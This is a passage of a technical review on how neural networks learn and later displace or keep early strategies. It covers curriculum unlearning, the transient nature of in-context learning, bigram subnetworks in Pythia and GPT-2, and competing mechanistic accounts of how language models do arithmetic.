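All these experiments kept the mix of examples constant during training. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, kept the total number of exceptions the same but varied when learners saw them. They asked 207 people to sort eight kinds of cartoon bug into good and bad. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six kinds, and the other two were exceptions.

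For each person, they also trained a small network with 32 hidden neurons on the same sequence of 240 examples. Over the sequence's five blocks, the share of exceptions either rose, stayed constant or fell. The table shows which strategy best described the learners' answers at the end.

| Order | Exceptions in each block | Networks: rule plus exceptions | Networks: rule only | People: rule plus exceptions |
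|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 0% rising to 50% | 51.4% | 19.4% | 65.3% |
| No curriculum | 25% throughout | 41.3% | 39.7% | 44.4% |
| Complex to simple | 50% falling to 0% | 29.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% |

Part of the difference comes from the data the networks trained on last. When Rubruck and colleagues trained all the networks on one more block with 25% exceptions, the complex-to-simple order no longer reduced accuracy on exceptions. The simple-to-complex order still improved it, but by 4.0 percentage points instead of 6.3. The simple-to-complex order therefore has a lasting but modest benefit in these networks.

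Rubruck and colleagues attribute the benefit to compression. A network that has learned only the rule represents the bugs mainly along one direction, good versus bad according to the rule, and largely ignores the other features. It therefore treats the exceptions like ordinary bugs and gets them wrong. To learn them, it has to expand its representation again. By the end, networks trained from simple to complex separated the two exceptions much more clearly than networks trained without a curriculum.

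In the process Rubruck and colleagues call "unlearning", the network keeps the rule and adds to it. The separation between good and bad bugs along the rule's direction was about the same with and without the curriculum. The difference was an additional direction for the exceptions. The rule still gives the right answer for six of the eight bugs, so a network that deleted it would have to learn those answers again. Rubruck and colleagues did not ablate either direction, so the result doesn't show whether the rule still pushes the network towards the wrong answer on exceptions.

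A second experiment supports the role of compression but suggests that it explains only part of the benefit. The curriculum improved performance on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points in networks that had first practised a different one-feature rule, but by only 1.8 points in networks that had practised a rule requiring two features and so had less compressed representations. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer, this difference disappeared, as their account predicts. But both groups of frozen networks gained about 11 points even though their representations could not expand, so some of the benefit must have another cause, possibly the larger number of exceptions at the end of the curriculum.

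A shortcut learned early in training can also persist when the task changes. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) compares small versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related model that reuses the same weights in every layer, on a multi-step reasoning task. BERT's later layers attended to a single token in the first clause, which the paper treats as a sign of a shortcut. This pattern weakened only slightly after training on a new version of the task. ALBERT appeared to learn a general solution.

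Networks can still come to rely on a shortcut that was uninformative early in training if later training rewards it. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added textures to photographs of ten kinds of object. On images where texture and object disagreed, networks correctly identified 30.5% of objects when the texture had initially been uninformative, and 8.8% when it had matched the object in 75% of early examples.

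Park and colleagues then continued training on images where the texture was highly predictive. After one pass through this data, accuracy in the first group fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. In the bug experiment, the later training data contained more and more examples that the simple rule got wrong, and it had the opposite effect.

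## In-context learning: a general strategy that is later displaced

A network can also learn a flexible strategy first and later abandon it for one that relies on memorised answers. The networks trained on wrong labels turned to memorisation after learning the general rule because the rule could not fit those labels. In the experiments below, the networks abandon the early strategy even though it can solve every training example.

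The early strategy is *in-context learning*, which means working out the answer from examples in the prompt. *In-weights learning* means recalling it from training. In this invented prompt, X and Y stand for pictures of two handwritten characters:

```
X 24   Y 25   X ?
```

A network can find the earlier X in the prompt and copy the number after it, or it can remember from training that X goes with 24. If the prompt swaps 24 and 25, copying gives 25 and memory still gives 24, so the swapped prompt is a conflict input. Copying from the prompt is in-context learning, and it is the general mechanism because it also works for labels the network has never seen with these characters.

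### An ability that fades while the loss falls

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on 20 images each of 1,600 handwritten characters. A training sequence had eight labelled images followed by a final image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the final image, and each character kept its label throughout training, so a model could solve the task either by copying the label from the sequence or by using a label memorised during training.

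To measure in-context learning, the researchers relabelled two characters as 0 and 1, at random for each sequence. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, although the training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the network slowly got better at labelling characters that did not appear earlier in the prompt. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it missed the decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

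In-context learning faded at every network depth tested. When token codes from the LLaMA language models replaced the images, it also faded in every run where it had appeared. It faded more slowly with more classes, probably because the network saw each class less often. A moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes also delayed the fading, but with a very uneven mix, in-context learning never appeared.

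Weight regularisation favoured the general mechanism, much as it did in modular addition. With a penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning lasted to the end of the runs and in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than in-weights learning. When the penalty's coefficient exceeded 0.0001, however, in-context learning became transient again and in-weights learning did not develop. Penalising only the attention layers did not prevent in-context learning from declining, but penalising the feed-forward layers or the image encoder reduced the decline.

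Without a penalty on large weights, a slightly lower loss is enough to favour memory. Singh and colleagues suggest that in-context learning has a slightly higher loss because attention never matches two images perfectly.

### The hybrid strategy that takes over

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025), a follow-up study, found that the networks end up relying on more than memory. It reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. The transformer learned 12,800 classes from prompts with only two labelled images. The table shows the tests, using invented labels. In training, X goes with 24, Y with 25, A with 7 and B with 8.

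| Test | Prompt | Answer from the context | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X 0, Y 1, X ? | 0 | Not among the labels shown |
| Memory alone | A 7, B 8, X ? | No match | 24 |
| Memory with the right label shown | A 24, B 8, X ? | No match | 24 |
| Swapped labels | X 25, Y 24, X ? | 25 | 24 |

By the end of training, the network chose correctly between the two labels in the third test 98.7% of the time. But when the right label was missing from the prompt, as in the second test, its accuracy was only 0.08%, even after much longer training. Its weights stored which label belonged to X, but the network could use that information only if the label was in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

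Attention heads in the second layer carry out this strategy. They attend from the final image to the label it had in training, regardless of which image that label now follows, and copy the label to the output. To confirm the copying, the researchers ran one second-layer head at a time and set how it divided its attention between the two labels. The network's answer followed this division almost perfectly.

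The first layer contributes almost nothing to the output directly. Removing its direct contribution lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 98.5%. But the second layer depends on it for the *keys* that determine where its heads attend and the *values* they copy. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without the first layer's contribution to the keys and to 59.3% without its contribution to the values, compared with 50% for guessing.

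### The first layer changes and the second stays

In-context learning used the same second-layer heads. While it dominated, first-layer heads copied information about each image to the label after it. The second-layer heads then attended to the label whose image matched the final one, and copied that label. Such second-layer heads are called *induction heads*, and also occur in language models.

During the switch, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous image and began attending to the label itself. The second layer could keep comparing the final image with what the first layer stored at each label. After the switch, this was probably a typical image of the character that the label belonged to in training, though Singh and colleagues could not verify this directly.

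They tested this account by combining layers from different checkpoints. When they paired the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from each earlier checkpoint, in-context learning rose and fell as it had in the original network, except at the very start. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and used second layers from later ones, behaviour hardly changed. The change that caused the switch must therefore lie in the first half of the network. That half also includes the input embeddings, so the evidence that the heads in particular are responsible comes from their attention patterns.

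In-context learning eventually stopped determining the network's answers, but half of its mechanism stayed in use. The second-layer heads remained and received different input. This differs somewhat from the reuse described for BERT, where later heads seem to depend on what earlier ones compute. A researcher who found the same second-layer heads before and after the switch could wrongly conclude that in-context learning had survived.

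The two strategies overlapped from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. In that period, the swapped-label test shows only which strategy was stronger. The new-label test can detect in-context learning even when the hybrid strategy is stronger, because the hybrid strategy has no remembered label to copy in that test. Accuracy on the new-label test also declined, so the hybrid strategy did not simply override an intact in-context mechanism.

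### Why the temporary strategy appears at all

It is puzzling that the network develops in-context learning first if it ends up using the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues argue that progress towards the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning form.

The researchers first trained a network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve. Its loss stayed high for a long time. When they gave the network the second layer saved at the end of the ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly. Because in-context learning had already helped shape that layer, they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on prompts that require the hybrid strategy. Only layers saved after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to develop.

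The hybrid strategy can develop without in-context learning, although the two share attention heads. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed on nearly the same schedule.

After switching to ordinary training data, networks that had mastered the hybrid strategy did not develop in-context learning, while those that had only begun to learn the strategy developed in-context learning temporarily. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition *strategy coopetition*.

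### A minimal model

Their mathematical model reduces the network to four vectors, which gradient descent adjusts towards the target values a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*. Vector a stands for the part that only in-context learning uses, d for the part that only the hybrid strategy uses, and b and c for the shared second layer. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

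The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every element of one vector by every element of the next, so a strategy works only if all its parts are right. The first factor is the error of in-context learning, and the second is the error of the hybrid strategy. The model multiplies them, so reducing either one lowers the loss. The constant μ keeps the first factor above zero, so only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to its minimum. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, with strength α.

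A simplified version shows how the switch happens. Suppose the network has learned the shared parts, and scale all the targets to length 1. If y is the share of a that it has learned and x is the share of d, the loss becomes

L = ((1 − y)² + μ)(1 − x)² + αx²y²

Singh and colleagues set μ and α to 0.1. They gave d 160 elements and the other vectors 20 each, which makes d slower to learn. In-context learning therefore emerges first, giving a loss of 0.1 at y = 1 and x = 0. Raising x to 0.5 halves the loss to 0.05. Because having both is penalized, reducing y then lowers the loss further, which in turn favors a higher x. Training ends at x = 1 and y = 0, where the loss is zero. If μ is zero, however, in-context learning already brings the loss to zero, so training does not push the network to switch.

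The full model reproduced the rise and fall. It also showed a brief setback in the hybrid strategy, which the researchers then found in the real network's loss. In some runs, the model never got past the initial plateau. The best support for the model comes from a prediction about training data. If imperfect matching puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, then making an exact match available should make it last. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting an exact copy of the final image among the labelled examples. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, but there it had not fully faded by the end of the run even with ordinary data.

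### Predicting which strategy wins

The coopetition model explains how a switch can happen, but not when to expect one in a given network. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts the timing from the number of different tasks in the training data. In the paper's simplest experiment, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of D urns with different mixtures of colours. A memorising network infers which urn from training the balls came from, while a generalising network counts the colours so far, which also works for new urns.

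After N training steps, their formula gives the log-odds in favour of memorising as

η = c·N^(1−p)·ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the training loss that memorising saves, and ΔK is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The constants c and p, and a third one inside ΔK, come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Early in training, ΔK dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with N, and the two strategies are equally strong at

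N\* = (ΔK / (c·ΔL))^(1/(1−p))

With more urns, memorising is more complex and reduces the loss by less, so the switch comes later. If p were 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would quadruple the time before the switch. Across three kinds of task, the predicted balance between the strategies correlated with the measured one at 0.98 or higher, though the prediction was less accurate for the latest switches. The formula describes only the network's outputs, which could be a mixture of the two strategies' predictions even if the network has no separate component for each.

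Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on K random processes, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and found two thresholds in K. Below the first, K₁, the networks memorised the processes without first learning the best general strategy. Between K₁ and a higher threshold, K₂, they learned the general strategy and later lost it. The time between learning and losing it grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ made the strategy last about four times as long. Above K₂, Gibson and colleagues expect the strategy to last indefinitely, though no finite training run can prove this.

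They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits and the upper one to a limit on how many processes the network can encode. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) had already argued in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* that learning speed rather than capacity explains which strategy appears. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no capacity limit and predicts permanent generalisation only if memorising no longer lowers the loss.

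The part that survived the switch was also different in Gibson and colleagues' networks. The first layer attended to the previous symbol under both strategies, while the second changed from finding matches to averaging over the sequence. The reverse happened with the handwritten characters, so which components survive a switch seems to depend on the task.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) questions whether training switches between rival strategies. It argues that the general solution is a rough approximation of the memorising one, and that training passes through it before reaching the memorising solution. That would explain why a general strategy appears without any reward for generalising. It is less clear how the argument applies to the character networks, whose first-layer heads changed function.

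The order can also reverse. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, found that networks start with whichever strategy is easier to learn. Their networks started with in-context learning when there were 1,623 characters to memorise, but with only 100 they started with memory and moved to in-context learning later. The final strategy depended more on how reliable each source of information was. Labels that changed often during training favoured in-context learning, while fixed labels favoured memory. But in-context learning persisted with fixed labels when the prompts were always right. These runs lasted only 50,000 steps, so it might have faded later.

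### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have shown a large language model gradually losing ordinary in-context learning, such as the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. Singh and colleagues (2023) point out that natural language has many distinct items, some far more common than others, and both properties delayed the decline of in-context learning in their experiments.

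The closest evidence comes from *Dual Process Learning*, in which Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied a language model's narrower ability to tell new nouns from new adjectives by sentence structure, as in "the gluck is wug". They trained probes on the activations for real words in BERT models saved during pretraining, then tested the probes on sentences where random vectors replaced the words. The probes' accuracy rose early and fell to chance by the end of pretraining. They report a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that predicts the next token. However, since the probes learned from real words, their accuracy may have fallen partly because the models' vectors for real words became less like random vectors as training went on.

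When real words appeared in the wrong positions, as in "The happy is dog", later checkpoints relied more on the word itself and less on its place in the sentence. This is the same shift from context to memory, although the evidence again comes only from probes.

Anand and colleagues found a way to keep both strategies in small transformers trained on a similar artificial task. Early in training, they reset all the word codes at regular intervals, which made memorising words of little use. They then stopped the resets. The finished networks relied on memory for common words and on context for rare or new ones. A penalty on the squared weights did not preserve the ability to handle new words.

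## Pretrained language models: word-pair statistics and arithmetic heuristics

Most of the networks discussed so far learned tasks that researchers had designed, each with a known shortcut and a known general rule. Language models learn to predict the next token in large amounts of ordinary text, and pick up abilities such as arithmetic in the process. The weights that can reproduce their early word-pair predictions remain essential to next-word prediction in the finished model. Researchers disagree about whether language models form a general mechanism for arithmetic at all.

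### A small subnetwork that predicts word pairs

A *bigram* is a pair of neighbouring tokens. The simplest useful way to predict text is to choose the token that most often follows the current one, such as "butter" after "peanut". At a stage early in pretraining, language models' predictions closely resemble these bigram frequencies. Later, the models make more use of the rest of the text.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the word-pair rule in finished Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They used the same kind of mask search as Bhaskar and colleagues, but over single weights instead of whole heads and feed-forward blocks. The search minimised

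loss = (mismatch between the masked model's predictions and word-pair frequencies) + λ × (average mask value)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty for keeping weights. The search excludes the embedding and unembedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores.

In every model, the search found a subnetwork whose predictions closely matched the word-pair frequencies. Chang and Bergen measured the match by *surprisal*, which is high when a model gives the actual next token a low probability. The best subnetworks' surprisals correlated at more than 0.95 with those of the word-pair rule, compared with 0.58–0.74 for the full models. The match stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the token codes, were enough for a correlation of 0.959.

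Finding such a subnetwork is only weak evidence that the model contains the rule, as with the searches over BERT's single weights. In a control, Chang and Bergen gave Pythia 1B random weights everywhere except in the token codes and a few rescaling parameters, and the search still reached a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. These searches did not penalize size, and searches without that penalty usually keep about half the weights, so the control does not show that 0.17% of a random network would do as well.

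The overlap between the bigram subnetwork and the one found by ordinary pruning is better evidence. Chang and Bergen repeated the search with the full model's predictions as the target, to find a small subnetwork that preserves as much of the model's general ability as possible. In Pythia 1B, this subnetwork kept 0.93% of the weights but contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. In the other models, the overlap was about 4 to 13 times the chance level.

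The smallest subnetworks from this second search also matched the word-pair rule better than they matched the full model, even though the search did not use word-pair frequencies. The word-pair rule seems to be an efficient way to predict text under a tight limit on size. This is a reason to be cautious about pruning in general, since a heavily pruned model may behave like an early shortcut only because the shortcut needs few weights.

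### What the finished model uses these weights for

When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork from the finished models, the models could no longer write coherent text. GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. The damage was similar to, and sometimes greater than, that from removing the slightly larger subnetwork found by ordinary pruning. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

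The collapse after removing the word-pair rule suggests that later layers need what these weights compute. If the rule only contributed to the final scores alongside other parts of the model, the model should still have been able to use the rest of the context without it. Most of the bigram subnetwork is in feed-forward blocks, and the first layer's block holds more of it than any other part of the model. In the full models, this first layer shifts the residual stream from representing the current token towards representing the next one.

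Chang and Bergen measured this change by how far a linear map has to rotate each layer's stream to match the stream at the end of the model. In GPT-2 large, the typical rotation fell from 70.5 degrees before the first layer to 46.3 degrees after it. The bigram subnetworks produced a similar shift, while random subnetworks of the same size produced a much smaller one. The finished model therefore seems to reuse the early weights as a first step in predicting the next token.

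Chang and Bergen measured average loss over ordinary text, which does not show whether the finished model still makes word-pair predictions and overrides them. They do not claim that it does. To test this, a researcher would need text in which the usual word pair is wrong, such as an article on allergies where "allergy" should follow "peanut", and would have to check whether the bigram weights still directly raise the score for "butter".

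The way the subnetwork changed during training also suggests reuse. At each of 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, Chang and Bergen estimated how well a subnetwork of a given size could reproduce the word-pair rule. The match was best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's behaviour had come closest to the rule. The model was therefore still getting better at encoding word-pair information while its predictions were already moving away from the rule.

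After that, the information became harder to extract. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. The subnetwork also spread into more layers and into the attention heads. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly adapted the early weights for more nuanced predictions. If so, the shortcut survived in a changed form, with some of its weights also used for those predictions.

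### Induction heads

Induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current word and copy what followed it, let language models go beyond word-pair statistics. Suppose a story introduces a woman called Ada Quill. When "Ada" appears again, word-pair frequencies might favour "Lovelace", but an induction head raises the score for "Quill".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using the preceding text. The timing did not match any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition.

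An induction head is more flexible than a table of word pairs, but it is still a heuristic with its own conflict inputs. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after the change. The later model did worse where a repeated token was followed by something different from the last time. In the invented story, this would happen if a second Ada appeared with another surname.

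Induction heads may come later partly because they need more training signal when the text is longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, for a simplified task and a modified transformer, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length. A word-pair rule needs only one token, so it does not face this delay.

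Small models give the clearest evidence of what happens to the earlier behaviour. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes transformers trained on an artificial task, with induction heads in the second layer. Early in training, the first-layer heads helped to reduce the loss by contributing directly to the output. By the end, removing that direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The trained model therefore barely relied on the direct route, but the second layer may still have reused what the first layer learned early on, because the ablation left the first layer's input to the second intact.

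### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Pretrained language models may do arithmetic entirely with heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. The test problems were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and covered all four basic operations with numbers up to 300. Each number was a single token, so the models could not work through it digit by digit as people do on paper.

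Swaps between problems showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last token. In Llama3-8B, feed-forward blocks from about the middle of the model onwards then produce the answer. What such a block adds to the residual stream is a sum over its neurons,

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

where h is how strongly a neuron responds to the problem and v is a fixed vector. In many of the important neurons, h was high for a simple pattern of numbers and v raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation.

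For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. It responds to 226 − 68, but by itself it can't distinguish the right answer, 158, from 157. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of all numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for all numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. (These two neurons are invented, but the models have neurons of both types.) If each neuron adds 1, 168 and 178 get only 2 because they leave a different remainder. Only 158 gets 3, so the right answer gets the highest score although none of the three neurons has computed it.

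Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*. Their main types of heuristic respond to a range, a remainder, a pattern of digits or two identical numbers. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem and pass information to later layers instead of making particular answers more likely. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one type. It matched a neuron to a heuristic if that heuristic should apply to at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most.

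To test whether the patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and generally fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, which makes sense if several heuristics support each answer. In a second test, they chose which neurons to remove for each problem based on all the heuristics that fit it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit.

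These ablations show that the neurons matter for the answers their patterns predict. They do not rule out a single algorithm, though, because a model using one would also need neurons that respond to particular results. For example, the model could first compute 158 accurately and then use range and last-digit neurons to turn the result into a token. Removing those neurons would cause the same selective errors.

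A general algorithm should make few errors within its range, but the models made a noticeable number. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had no fewer matching neurons, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer because some failed to respond or raised its score too little.

### Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B

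To check whether the bag of heuristics had replaced an older mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the heuristic neurons that would last to the end made up an average of 79% of the total contribution from all heuristic neurons. The remaining heuristics slowly lost importance as other heuristics replaced them.

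Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. If a separate mechanism had been solving the problems earlier in training, the model should still have answered some of them correctly at the early checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the heuristics emerged steadily and did not replace an earlier mechanism.

That conclusion covers only training from step 23,000 onward. They started there because it was the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, but about a sixth of training was already over. The comparison therefore leaves out the period when the model was still learning to calculate, which is when a crude first rule would most likely have appeared.

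### Addition as rotation

According to a rival account, language models add numbers using angles, as the small networks that learned modular addition did. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models' code for a number a is roughly a linear combination of

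a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosine and sine place the number on a circle, with positions repeating every T steps, and the first term places it on a straight line. Together they form a spiral-like shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a *helix*.

To add 36 and 59 on the dial with ten positions, a model starts at 6 and moves 9 positions, past 0 to 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the dial with 100 positions, the same procedure gives 95, and the straight line distinguishes 95 from 195. The information on the dials partly overlaps, which should make the result more reliable when each position is slightly inaccurate.

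Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replacing the residual stream at that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activation. A polynomial without the helix's periodic terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

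In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of the most important neurons with a formula made of these dials and lines. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones and ablated all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

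Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model represents 36 and 59 as helices and produces a helix for their sum, 95, but they could not isolate the step that combines the first two helices into the third. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. They also accept that this could be one of several methods, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

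A dial-like code alone is also not evidence that a model can add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that such codes grow smoothly from the start of language pretraining, without the abrupt transition seen in grokking. The paper attributes this to the varied contexts in which numbers occur in text. The codes could therefore exist before any addition procedure uses them, just as some of BERT's word-matching heads may have existed before fine-tuning.

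### An approximate path and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the same sum, 36 + 59. They trained 30 million *features* to replace the model's feed-forward neurons, which are harder to interpret. They then drew a graph of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer.

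In this graph, the model computes the sum along two paths. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, which handles only the last digit, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the exact answer.

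This combination works only if the approximate path is off by less than about five. If it had estimated 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been off by ten. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report similar errors in Llama 3 8B. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A mechanism that only estimated magnitudes would be off by 1 or 2 more often. However, the test used a different model and longer sums, so it does not confirm the two paths in Claude.

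Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit feature in text that did not look like arithmetic. The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the last two digits of the right year again come from 36 + 59. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses this part of its addition procedure in very different contexts.

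The graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original model, so interventions on the original are stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The three studies asked different questions of partly different models.

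| Study | Models | Problems | Main causal tests | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, numbers up to 300 | Removing neurons according to the patterns they respond to | Many heuristics each add a little to the answer's score |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Mainly sums of numbers up to 99 | Replacing activations with fitted helices | Rotating number codes produces a code for the sum |
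| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-digit sums, alone and within other text | Suppressing and swapping features | An approximate path and a last-digit path combine |

The heuristic and trigonometric accounts cover two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Much of it could come from describing the same mechanism in different terms. A neuron that uses the period-10 component of the sum's representation responds to every result with a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern heuristic. They would classify a neuron that uses the period-2 component as a remainder heuristic. The two paths in Claude could likewise use the same number representations, one coarsely and the other precisely.

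The accounts do conflict over whether a single procedure produces the answer. In the trigonometric account, GPT-J has encoded the whole sum by about layer 18, and later neurons only translate it into the output. In the bag-of-heuristics account, the answer comes from adding up many partial hints. Some of the neurons reported in the second account also fit the first poorly, such as those that respond to remainders after division by 7 or to two identical numbers.

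One could test the disagreement by inserting a helix for a different sum into GPT-J at layer 18 and recording how the heuristic neurons respond. If they all switched to patterns that fit the new sum, they would be reading out a finished result. If some kept responding to the original two numbers and still raised the old answer, those neurons would be separate heuristics. The published swaps measure the effect on the answer's score, which could rise in either case.

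*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that some earlier swaps of supposed addition mechanisms failed to adjust carried digits correctly. It therefore questions whether the known circuits are the model's real procedure or only an incidental part of it. It also finds no consensus on whether language models rely on heuristics or on more abstract reasoning.

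### Surviving heuristics or no general mechanism

A finished model may contain heuristics for either of two reasons. An early heuristic may have survived alongside a general mechanism, as the first-line rule did in the variable-tracing network. Alternatively, a general mechanism may never have formed because enough heuristics together gave good answers. The terms for layering apply only to the first case, since the second has no general mechanism that could override the heuristics or build on them.

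Pythia-6.9B has near-zero arithmetic accuracy without its heuristic neurons. This is evidence against a general mechanism that works independently of those neurons, but the same result would occur if a general mechanism used them as parts. The arithmetic evidence therefore supports the claim that many heuristics suffice more strongly than the claim that early heuristics survived, but it does not fully establish the first claim.

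How well heuristics work depends on the model. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so whatever method it uses does not work for all such sums, even if it computes with angles. Llama3.1-8B's 98% accuracy is harder to interpret, because either a large set of heuristics or a slightly noisy general algorithm could produce it.

There is better evidence from other abilities that shortcuts and more general methods coexist. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it works out Texas as an intermediate step, but "shortcut" reasoning also contributes to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the two-step route was strong enough to decide the answer on this prompt.

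In another prompt, the model had to evaluate (4 + 5) × 3. According to the graph, the features for 4 + 5 pushed directly towards answering 9 and also supplied the 9 needed to reach 27. The model seems to override the first effect of these features and reuse the second. But the study covers only the finished model, so it can't show whether the direct push towards 9 or the shortcut to Austin developed before the general route.

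### Checkpoint studies from 2026

Several 2026 studies follow larger models through pretraining, which could in principle supply the missing history. The most direct, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), used checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. The prompts contained labelled examples. In some prompts, two labels appeared twice each, so a model could succeed by copying a repeated label. In others, four labels appeared once each, and the model had to find the label for the right class.

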